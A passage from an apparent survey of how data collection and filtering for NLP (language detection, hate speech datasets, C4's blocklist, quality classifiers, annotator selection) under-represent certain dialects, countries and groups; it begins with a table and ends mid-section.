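| Detector | African American-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | African American-aligned, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
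|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

For longer tweets the gaps were mostly small, and Twitter's detector did better on the African American-aligned ones. But 42% of all African American-aligned tweets had five words or fewer. If each group wrote 1,000 tweets of that length, a researcher who kept only those Twitter marked as English would have 540 from the African American-aligned group and 737 from the other. The first group would seem to have written 27% fewer tweets.

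These tests are old, and developers may have improved the detectors since. The loss was avoidable even then. Blodgett and colleagues raised the share of strongly African American-aligned tweets recognised as English from 80.1% to 99.5% by combining langid.py with their own model.

A more basic problem for speakers of many smaller languages is that no reliable detector exists for their language. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) reports this for all of Senegal's national languages except Wolof. People also mix languages within a post or write one language in two scripts, which causes detectors to make mistakes. For these reasons, *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate speech datasets in African languages, built its own detector. The choice of detector can also change which language a post is labelled as. In *Detecting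 Linguistic Diversity on Social Media* (2025), two detectors disagreed on 76,007 tweets. When the disagreement was between English and te reo Māori, the Māori language, the first detector usually labelled the tweet English and the second labelled it Māori. Comparing detectors doesn't show which one is right, but a researcher who uses only one won't see where they disagree.

### Posts that disappear before collection

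Researchers often collect posts weeks or years after people wrote them. By then some people have deleted their posts or made their accounts private, and moderators have removed other posts. On 4 March 2025, about a week after they stopped recording TikTok posts, Bekavac and Mayer checked the posts again and found that 23% were no longer available. Of the political posts, 54% were still online, compared with 79% of the rest. The percentages imply that about one post in ten was political, so the comparison includes fairly few political posts.

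These disappearances may explain most of TikTok's missing quarter, since the share of posts that the research tool returned was close to the share still online. The tool doesn't show why a post is missing, so researchers can't tell whether its author deleted it or a moderator removed it. A hate speech dataset is likely to contain little of the abuse that moderators recognise most easily. It also leaves out people whose harmless posts moderators removed by mistake. Meta and TikTok require researchers to delete their copies of posts that later become unavailable, so a dataset can keep shrinking after collection.

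### Which countries speak for a shared language

A dataset labelled "Spanish" may contain Spanish from only one or two countries. This matters because insults vary between countries. For example, the verb "fregar" can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain but not in Ecuador.

In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau and colleagues gathered 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages. For the Twitter datasets in English, Arabic and Spanish, they looked up which countries the people who wrote the tweets were from. They compared that mix of countries with the mix among Twitter users, Facebook and Instagram users, and all speakers of each language.

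| Language | Countries that supply most authors | Examples of under-represented countries |
|---|---|---|
| English | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

Richer countries were generally over-represented compared with both the wider social media population and all speakers of each language. Twitter's user base explains part of this, especially for English, and researchers' choices explain much of the rest. The largest Arabic dataset contains 403,688 tweets, about 84% of all the labelled Arabic items in the survey, and its makers deliberately chose users in Jordan. A Chilean team searched for Chilean insults. Such choices are reasonable for a local tool but become a problem when someone combines the datasets and treats the result as Arabic or Spanish in general.

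Makers of English datasets almost never mentioned a country, so users can't easily tell which countries the posts come from. The country estimates are also weakest for English, because Tonneau and colleagues could locate the writers of only 8% of the English posts, compared with 52% of the Arabic and 27% of the Spanish. If Americans are more willing than Indians to share their location, for instance, the estimated American share is too high.

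### Detectors tested on an ordinary day

Test data usually pass through the same filters, so a high score can hide these losses. *HateDay* provides a more realistic test. Tonneau and colleagues started with the 375 million tweets posted on 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and for each of four countries where Twitter users write mainly in English: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Three annotators labelled each tweet. The original collection captured tweets ten minutes after people posted them, so moderators had little time to remove any. The samples still depended on language detection and profile locations, but not on keywords.

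On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The researchers tested publicly available detectors using average precision, a score that is high when a detector ranks hateful posts above the others. The detectors averaged 9.4% on *HateDay*, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87.2% on sentences written to test them.

Much of that fall occurs because hateful posts are rarer on an ordinary day than in the datasets. Suppose a detector flags 80% of hateful posts and mistakenly flags 5% of the others. In 10,000 posts from a dataset that is 31% hateful, which is typical of English hate speech datasets, it flags 2,480 hateful posts and 345 others, so 88% of its flags are correct. On an ordinary day, 10,000 posts contain 70 hateful ones. The detector flags 56 of them and about 497 others, so only 10% of its flags are correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but on an ordinary day a platform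 that deleted everything it flagged would remove about nine harmless posts for each hateful one.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the detectors' performance. The best detector for each language averaged 23.1% on European languages but 9.3% on Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. To find out why, Tonneau and colleagues used the survey by Yu and colleagues to compare the groups that existing datasets cover with the groups that people attacked that day. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in the datasets for two-thirds of the languages and countries. Detectors did better where the datasets matched Twitter more closely (a correlation of 0.76), but their performance showed no clear relationship with the amount of labelled data. This suggests that data about the groups people actually attack would help more than additional data of the same kind. But the correlation rests on 12 samples, some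 of which contained very few hateful tweets (only 31 in the Kenyan sample).

Random sampling also captured hate that many definitions omit, including caste-based attacks in the Indian sample. Its main drawback is the amount of labelling it requires, since annotators had to read 240,000 tweets to find fewer than 2,000 hateful ones.

### Depression and the people who disclose it

To build a dataset for detecting depression, researchers often search public posts for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression". They treat the users who wrote them as the depressed group and choose other users for comparison. This method is cheap and needs no medical records, but the depressed group includes only people who have a diagnosis and are willing to announce it.

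Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 10,000 users have depression, that half of these have a diagnosis, and that one in 20 of those diagnosed mentions it publicly. A search for these mentions finds 25 people. The other 975 remain in the pool of users available for comparison and make up almost 10% of it. Some of the people the classifier is trained to treat as mentally healthy are therefore depressed.

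The people this method misses are unlikely to be a random selection. Getting a diagnosis depends on access to a doctor, as did spending in the American health care program that underestimated Black patients' needs. Stigma makes people less likely to disclose a diagnosis, and the search phrase only finds posts in its own language. If two communities have equal rates of depression but one has fewer doctors or more stigma, that community will supply fewer examples and may look healthier. Researchers can avoid this by recruiting volunteers and assessing them directly, although volunteers aren't a random selection either.

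### Data access since 2023

In February 2023 Twitter announced the end of free access to its API, and Reddit soon made a similar change. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public Facebook and Instagram posts, in 2024. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, report that X charged $100 a month for 10,000 tweets and $5,000 for a million. At the rate of hate in the Nigerian sample, 10,000 tweets would include about 16 hateful ones. At the $5,000 package's price per tweet, the full day of posts behind *HateDay* would cost nearly $1.9 million. Some researchers have turned to search engines instead. *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) compared Google's results with data from Reddit and X and found that the search results give a biased picture of what people post.

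The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, but they must belong to a non-profit institution and study risks to the European Union. An Indian team studying caste abuse in India would therefore have to show that its research concerns a risk to the European Union.

Even eligible researchers have struggled to get access to platform data. Mimizuka and colleagues received 180 survey responses from researchers and interviewed 19 people between October 2024 and February 2025. TikTok had refused ten of the 21 survey respondents who had applied to it and accepted none. X had accepted nine of 31 and refused nine. One interviewee had asked X for data on hate speech and counter-speech, and the company replied that the question was not covered by the law.

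These barriers affect which communities researchers can study. Several interviewees said that Meta's follower limits suited the United States but hid important accounts in small countries. A researcher at a Latin American organisation that supports targets of online abuse did not apply for access to TikTok's tool because it was meant mainly for academics in the United States and Europe. Groups like this often know which insults a community faces, so it is harder to build datasets for the people who most need them when these groups are left out. But only one of the 19 interviewees worked in Latin America, and none in Africa or Asia, so the study probably understates the difficulties there.

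Access has improved in some respects since those interviews. Meta's lower follower limit lets researchers see many more small accounts. Bekavac and Mayer report that the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly over shortcomings in researchers' access to data, and preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken the same access rules. Researchers whom the platforms still turn away can reuse datasets from before 2023, but those datasets cover only the countries and keywords that earlier teams chose.

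## Collecting web text for language models: which languages are present and whose pages filters remove

Developers of large language models need far more text than a platform's research tool provides. They take most of it from the open web, usually through Common Crawl, the archive that supplied most of the text in Dolma. A community's writing reaches a model only if people have published it online and the developers' filters keep it.

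### How unevenly languages appear online

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, as Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, part of a World Bank atlas. The World Bank's August 2026 blog post *How well does AI speak your language?* adds that the languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

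The share of English on the web depends on what people count. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists English as the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0%. In Common Crawl's July 2026 collection, 40.6% of pages were in English, 1.3% in Turkish, and 0.7% each in Persian and Arabic, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *www state of multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, accounts for sites that publish in several languages and puts English at 20% and Chinese at 19%.

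Common Crawl's language figures are the most useful here because they describe the pages that developers download. Common Crawl says the figures come from a detector that recognises 160 languages, so they leave out thousands of smaller languages.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column is the first share divided by the second, so a value of 1 means the two shares are equal.

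| Language | Share of pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

Japanese has about 20 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Smaller languages have far less text. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models, reports that Khmer makes up 0.009% of Common Crawl and Maltese 0.003%. Only about one page in 10,000 is in Tagalog, because people in the Philippines mostly use English online.

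When a language has few web pages, a handful of publishers can supply much of its text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media articles made up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 8.3% of the Turkmen pages in FineWeb2, a large multilingual corpus. The share was only 0.2% for Chinese, because Chinese has so much other text. A model trained on FineWeb2 therefore learns a good deal of its Uyghur from government media.

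This shortage may already affect who uses AI. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) estimate in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* that the share of people who use AI is about 20% lower in countries whose languages have little data, after adjusting for social and economic differences. This comparison can't show that language is the cause, because the countries may also differ in ways the adjustment doesn't cover.

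### Mislabelled text in small languages

A corpus may also contain less of a language than its label indicates. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) reports a manual check of 205 collections, each containing one language's text from one of five large public datasets. Fifty-one volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each collection and marked whether each line was usable text in the right language. Between them they knew roughly 70 languages, and they used dictionaries and web searches for the rest. For the three datasets of translations, they also checked whether the two sides matched.

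Fifteen of the 205 collections contained no correct line at all. Seven of these came from OSCAR, a corpus for training language models. Yet OSCAR looked excellent overall, because the result depends on how one takes the average:

- If every language counts equally, 87% of OSCAR's lines were correct. For mC4, another such corpus, the figure was 72%.
- If every language counts in proportion to its size, the figures rise to 99% and 93%.

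A developer who reads random lines from the whole corpus will see something close to the second pair of figures, because most lines are in large languages. A speaker of a small language is more likely to encounter the problems reflected in the first pair. However, Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately included the smallest collections, so even the first pair doesn't describe the average language in these corpora.

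Language detector errors do the most damage to corpora of small languages, because pages in those languages are rare. About 300 of every ten million Common Crawl pages are in Maltese. If a detector recognises 90% of those pages and wrongly labels one in 10,000 of the others as Maltese, it finds 270 real Maltese pages and about 1,000 false ones. Only 21% of the resulting "Maltese" corpus is then in Maltese. The same error rate would have no noticeable effect on an English corpus.

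Later corpora seem better. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus of minority languages, reports that on average 93% of the text was in the right language across the 653 languages checked. Its makers did the checking themselves and left out languages they couldn't identify, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. Languages with similar scripts are still confused with one another. *MC²* (2023) found misidentified text in the Uyghur sections of two large corpora.

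Cleaning rules can fail in small languages too. A rule that discards pages with few words, for instance, is stricter for Turkish than for English, because Turkish often puts into one word what English says in several. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes adapting cleaning rules separately to more than 1,000 languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025) argues that this takes a lot of time and computing, and proposes looking instead for documents that are unusual for their language.

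### Four filters and one web page

Developers filter web text because much of it is useless or harmful, and they usually combine several methods. To see how the methods differ, imagine a nurse in Manila who runs an English website about sexual health and adds a few paragraphs in Tagalog.

1. **Language detector.** Developers discard pages whose estimated probability of being in English is below a threshold. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) list several of these thresholds in *AboutMe*: 0.50 for Meta's LLaMA models, 0.65 for a corpus called RefinedWeb and 0.99 for C4, another widely used corpus. If the Tagalog paragraphs lower the nurse's score to 0.9, the page passes the first two but not the third.
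2. **Blocklist.** A blocklist is a list of words or websites whose presence causes text to be discarded. The program looks for each listed word, and a single match is enough. C4's list includes "sex", so the nurse's page fails here too.
3. **Toxicity classifier.** Developers remove sentences or pages that score above a threshold, as the makers of Dolma did. If the nurse quotes an insult that a patient received, that sentence may go, and so may harmless sentences in a dialect that the annotators took for rudeness.
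4. **Quality classifier.** Developers choose a reference source that they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and train a program to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. Pages that resemble the reference get high scores. A short, personal page is likely to score poorly however sound its advice.

Website blocklists cover whole sites rather than single pages. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes an adult-content blocklist with 3.7 million entries, created to control internet access in schools. The list includes some social networks because their users may post adult content, so a corpus maker who removes every listed site also loses what other users wrote there.

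### What C4's blocklist removed

C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus) is an English corpus made from Common Crawl's April 2019 collection. After running a language detector, its makers removed very short pages, lines without closing punctuation and other unwanted text. They then removed every page containing a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's compilers originally made it to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

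Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* to examine what the list had removed. The list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion. This removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the discarded documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

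A filter that reacts to a single word will tend to remove long documents. If each word has a small chance p of being on the list, a document of n words survives with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 10,000, a 400-word page has a 96% chance of being kept and a 1,400-word page has an 87% chance. A long medical or legal text is therefore more likely to be removed than a short advertisement, even if both use listed words at the same rate.

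Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Among 22 kinds of identity term, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to occur in removed pages. The researchers read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. In these cases the list mostly caught what its users wanted to remove, but it also discarded discussions of same-sex marriage.

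Removal rates differed most by dialect. Dodge and colleagues assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled, using a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets and census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. One reason is that a word list blocks a slur even when people have reclaimed it and are using it among themselves.

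Even so, the blocklist explains little of why African American English is so scarce in C4. The dialect made up 0.07% of C4's documents, or about 256,000. If these are the 58% that survived the blocklist, there were about 440,000 before, which is still only 0.11% of the larger corpus. Earlier steps, such as the strict language detector, may have removed others, and some people who speak the dialect write standard English on websites. The estimates are also uncertain because the model used to identify the dialect learned from short tweets rather than web pages.

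C4 also had little English from India, Pakistan and Nigeria, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 of its pages were hosted and found that 51.3% were in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages, there were 340 from India, six from Pakistan and three from Nigeria. Many websites use servers abroad, so the real differences are probably smaller.

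### Quality as resemblance

The quality filter for GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, is the best-studied filter of its kind. For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They trained a classifier to distinguish examples of good text from random Common Crawl pages. The good examples came from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and OpenWebText, a set of pages linked in popular Reddit posts. The classifier told the two kinds of text apart with 92% accuracy.

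It helps to write out what such a score means. Let R be how probable a text is among the reference sources and W how probable it is on the ordinary web. If the training data contain equal numbers of documents of each kind, an ideal classifier gives the text the score

R / (R + W)

A text that is nine times as likely to come from the reference sources as from elsewhere scores 0.9. The score doesn't measure whether the text is true, useful or well written. The choice of reference sources therefore determines whose writing scores well, and these sources draw on a narrow range of websites and people. In OpenWebText, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, with British and American news sites at the top. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men.

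To test the filter on writers from different backgrounds, Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They matched each school to census data for its area. Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, as did those from larger schools.

With the other factors held constant, a school's average score was one percentage point higher for each doubling of home values, and for each increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. These small differences add up. For example, one school might be in an entirely urban county and another in an entirely rural one. If 60% of adults in the first school's area have degrees, compared with 20% in the second's, and homes in the first area cost four times as much, the model predicts a gap of about 11 points. The rural location accounts for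 seven of those points.

These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. What students wrote about mattered more. Compared with opinion articles about food, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. So a student who wrote in the first person about a family restaurant was at a disadvantage wherever their school was.

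Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other measures of quality. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sources. Among 12,100 essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. The filter scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below amateur fan fiction. These results fit the formula, since news has a recognisable style whether or not it is accurate, and the reference sources contain little poetry.

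The school newspapers were not a random sample, because the schools had all chosen the same website template and very poor schools may have no online newspaper. GPT-3's developers used the scores to set each page's chance of being kept, so a lower score made exclusion more likely but not certain.

### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

School newspapers cover only one kind of writing. Lucy and colleagues looked for writers of all kinds, using the "about" pages where website owners describe themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites with such a page from 24 Common Crawl collections made between 2020 and 2023. Programs extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country when the page gave them. About three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations and the rest to individuals.

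The researchers then took another random page from each site and ran it through ten filters that developers had used before. Five compared the page with a reference source, one applied simple rules about length, repetition and common words, and four were language detectors. In one test of the filters that give scores, they removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and in another they kept only about the top tenth. In the first test, a filter that treated all occupations alike would remove about 10% of each occupation's pages.

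The quality classifier modelled on GPT-3's filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 23% of those by estate agents. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring tenth of pages, 38% of those by news correspondents and 37% of those by game developers remained. The figure for game developers rose to 43% when the only reference was text linked from Reddit. When the only reference was Wikipedia, pages by sopranos and conductors did well, while the filter removed 20% of pages by people who described themselves as "momma".

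In a statistical comparison, a page's topic usually had a stronger effect on its quality score than where its owner lived or whether the owner was an individual. Pages by people in more prestigious occupations scored slightly better. Organisations' pages scored worse than individuals', although Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse because organisations can afford editors. The rule-based filter, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Many organisations' pages were short lists of products.

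The rule-based filter also removed 47% of the pages in a group about fashion and women, compared with 19% of those about law. Many of the fashion pages were probably mostly pictures, with product names as the only text, and losing such pages does little harm to a model. But the filter removed 38% of illustrators' pages too. Losing an illustrator's explanation of a technique would matter more, and a filter that counts words can't distinguish it from a list of product names.

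Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers combine filters, so a real corpus could lose more pages than these tests show. Lucy and colleagues did not record race or gender, because few website owners state them and guessing would cause errors. Their data also leaves out people without a website of their own, including most who write only on social media.

### Language detectors on real web pages

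Where an author lives has more effect on language detection. In *AboutMe*, the popular detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Asian pages had the lowest scores on all four detectors, even when the researchers compared pages on the same topics. However, they found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages.

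Lucy and colleagues read some of the paragraphs that the detectors had classified as foreign. Some were in English but contained many names of local products, people or places. Others were in another language because the owner had written a bilingual page. The detector was right about those paragraphs, but a developer who discarded the whole page also lost its English text, which filtering by paragraph would have kept. The study probably understates the problem, since its sample included only pages that another detector had already rated as more likely English than not.

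For other languages, the usual tests make detectors look better than they are. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *CommonLID*, for which more than 80 annotators, mostly from language technology, marked the language of 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages. The researchers then ran eight detectors on these lines and on older test sets. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a detector finds most of a language's text and rarely labels other text as that language.

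GlotLID, the detector with the widest coverage, averaged 96.5 on professionally translated sentences in the languages it supports, but 68.6 on the new web text. The two test sets contain different languages, which may explain part of the drop. CLD2 had the highest average on web text, 79.3, but that average covered only 68 of the 109 languages.

For many small languages, the only text available for training language detectors is the Bible or other religious writing. A detector may then recognise a translated psalm but miss a football report in the same language. If developers use it to collect text, they gather more religious writing and train the next detector on that.

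*CommonLID* also depended on existing language detectors. Its annotators had no practical way to search the whole web for a rare language, so they checked text that the detectors had already found. Some volunteers had little to label because the detectors had found almost nothing in their language. General-purpose language models didn't solve the problem either. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, nearly matched GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages but scored 66.6 on African languages, compared with GlotLID's 90.6. More recent models may do better.

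### Women and men in filtered text

Filters affect the people a text mentions as well as its authors. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) studied this in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They first read 55 technical reports on language models and corpora, and found eight ways in which developers try to keep out harmful text:

- They train only on established sources such as Wikipedia and books.
- They start from pages that people have recommended, for example on Reddit.
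- They use a quality classifier.
- They use a toxicity classifier.
- They apply word lists or other fixed rules.
- They block particular websites.
- They involve people in choosing or checking the data.
- They rely on an internal safety policy.

Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters of three kinds: word lists, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers. They drew five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 collection. A program found people's names in the text and matched them to entries in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, where a person's entry often records their gender and place of birth. This gave four groups: Western men, Western women, post-colonial men and post-colonial women. "Post-colonial" here covers people from former colonies and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

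An average sample contained 128,025 mentions: 85,276 of Western men, 22,185 of Western women, 15,272 of post-colonial men and 5,292 of post-colonial women. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that the filters removed. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives women's share of the mentions that remained.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women | Women's share afterwards |
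|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 21.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 21.4% |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 21.5% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 21.4% |
| profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 22.1% |
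| Quality classifier, web text | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 24.7% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women more under-represented, but the effect is small. The Shutterstock list, which C4's makers used, removed mentions of women at almost twice the rate of mentions of men, yet women's share fell by only 0.3 percentage points. That share was already more than 28 points below half before any filtering, so dropping the word list would hardly change the balance.

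The web-text classifier, which used OpenWebText as its reference, removed 44% of the mentions of men and 33% of the mentions of women. This raised women's share by about three percentage points, even though the corpus contained fewer mentions of women than before. The proportion of post-colonial people, men and women together, stayed close to 16% under every filter.

Part of the original gap comes from the method. Wikidata has more entries for men than for women and more for Westerners than for others, so the program was more likely to recognise a man's name. It also missed people whom a text describes without naming, such as "a Dalit student". The 21.5% figure therefore covers only mentions of people with a Wikidata entry.

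The filters also differed in what they removed. The Shutterstock list most often matched sexual words, while Hatebase, a list of hate terms, mostly matched words about race and slavery. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. Some of the imbalance therefore comes from removing pornography, which many developers intend to do.

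The toxicity classifiers also flagged different sentences, so a developer's choice of classifier affects what counts as harmful. FastText, trained on Jigsaw's comments, flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Perspective flagged just 459. Of the sentences FastText flagged, profanity-check flagged only 36%.

These results don't contradict *AboutMe*, because Stranisci and Hardmeier count the people a text mentions, while Lucy and colleagues count the people who wrote it. If a filter removes a woman's blog about male footballers, the first study records a loss of men and the second records the loss of a sports blogger. Neither study measures how much writing by women the filters discard.

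### What filtering gains and what it costs

Without any filtering, a model would learn from spam, menu text, fragments of code and a great deal of pornography and abuse. Careful selection improves models. *FineWeb2* reports that models trained on its cleaned text did better than models trained on earlier multilingual datasets. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reports that better data in one language also improved a model's performance in others. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the finding gives speakers of small languages a reason to want good filters too. Maltese speakers, for example, need stricter filtering when most of the text labelled "Maltese" in a corpus is something else.

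More filtering can make models worse, however. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gao in which heavy use of the GPT-3 filter reduced models' performance on other tasks. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite another experiment in which models trained without toxic text were worse at recognising it. That weakness could hurt the people moderation is supposed to protect.

Quality filters are also a poor way to make text less harmful, so developers who want to remove abuse need a separate tool. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The web-text classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones.

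Word lists are the hardest of the four filters to defend, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against them because of what C4's list removed. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 instead detected toxic text but left it in the corpus, and used the detection results at a later stage. This keeps harmless pages that a classifier wrongly flags, but it also leaves real abuse in the training data.

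The four filter studies show whose text is removed, but none compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text to see how well each served the groups concerned. It is reasonable to expect a model to handle the kind of text that was removed worse, but the studies don't show by how much. Removal isn't always a loss to the author. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather not have their writing in a training corpus, particularly when nobody asked them.

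### How little developers disclose

Outsiders can rebuild a filter only if its makers describe it. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers became more open about their filters and then less so. In the earliest reports, developers paid little attention to harmful text. Around the start of the 2020s, several teams published their filters and sometimes the unfiltered data as well, which allowed Dodge and colleagues to study C4. Most later reports include neither the filtering programs nor their results.

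Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of how developers had filtered harmful text from the training data of ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Other reports are too vague to be useful. The report on Gemma, Google's family of models, says that the developers used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text, but it doesn't name these filters or give their thresholds. Many companies now concentrate on correcting a model's behaviour after pretraining, but this can't restore text that filters removed from the training data.

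Some developers do disclose their filters. Dolma's developers published theirs and checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects of English. The *FineWeb2* team released its data and the code for its filters. The reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier read date from 2024 or earlier, and some companies may have become more open since. When developers do not disclose their filters, researchers can test only reconstructions of older ones, and people who write web pages cannot find out whether a filter removed their work.

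## Choosing annotators: how the people who label change the labels

Labels made for one dataset can affect what is included in another. The toxicity filters that removed sentences from Dolma, for example, learned from crowdworkers' labels for Wikipedia comments. Other annotators might have labelled those comments differently, and several studies have measured how much labels vary between annotators.

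### Who gets to label

Researchers sometimes label data themselves, or ask students or outside experts to do it. For large datasets they usually hire crowdworkers through sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, or pay a contractor to recruit and manage annotators. Survey companies such as YouGov can provide a group of annotators that matches a country's population more closely.

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, 2026) describes a typical crowdsourced dataset, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus from the University of California, Berkeley. About 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States labelled some 50,000 comments, with an average of four workers per comment. Their median pay was $8.57 an hour.

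Crowdworkers differ from the wider population. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys in which most crowdworkers were aged 18 to 34, and women outnumbered men in the United States but not in most other countries. Rahman and colleagues note that people who don't speak African American English are over-represented on Mechanical Turk.

Entry requirements narrow the pool of annotators further. For their study, Goyal and colleagues asked a contractor for English speakers aged 18 to 35 in the United States. Candidates had to score at least 75% on test questions about toxicity, and the contractor chose those with the highest scores. The researchers kept ambiguous comments about African American and LGBTQ people out of the test, because marking those answers right or wrong would have imposed a view on the question they wanted to study.

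Quality checks can remove many people. For *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues recruited 1,228 American adults, asked them to confirm that they understood a definition of hate speech, and mixed three easy test items in with the real posts. They discarded the answers of the 371 people (30%) who did not pass, a far larger share than the Wikipedia test removed. Some of those people may have read the definition differently.

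The platform Mechanical Turk lets employers require a minimum approval rating, which is the percentage of a worker's earlier tasks that employers accepted. A worker who has had 20 of 200 tasks rejected has a rating of 90% and can't take a job that requires 95%. If employers reject answers that differ from the majority, this rule gradually removes people with unusual judgments. A task that works only on a computer shuts out people who go online only by phone. These effects follow from the requirements themselves, but their size is uncertain.

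### African American English and the "offensive" label

The best-known evidence that annotators matter concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two datasets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one with 24,783 tweets and the other with 99,996. They used Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset (0.42) and with "abusive" in the larger one (0.35), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

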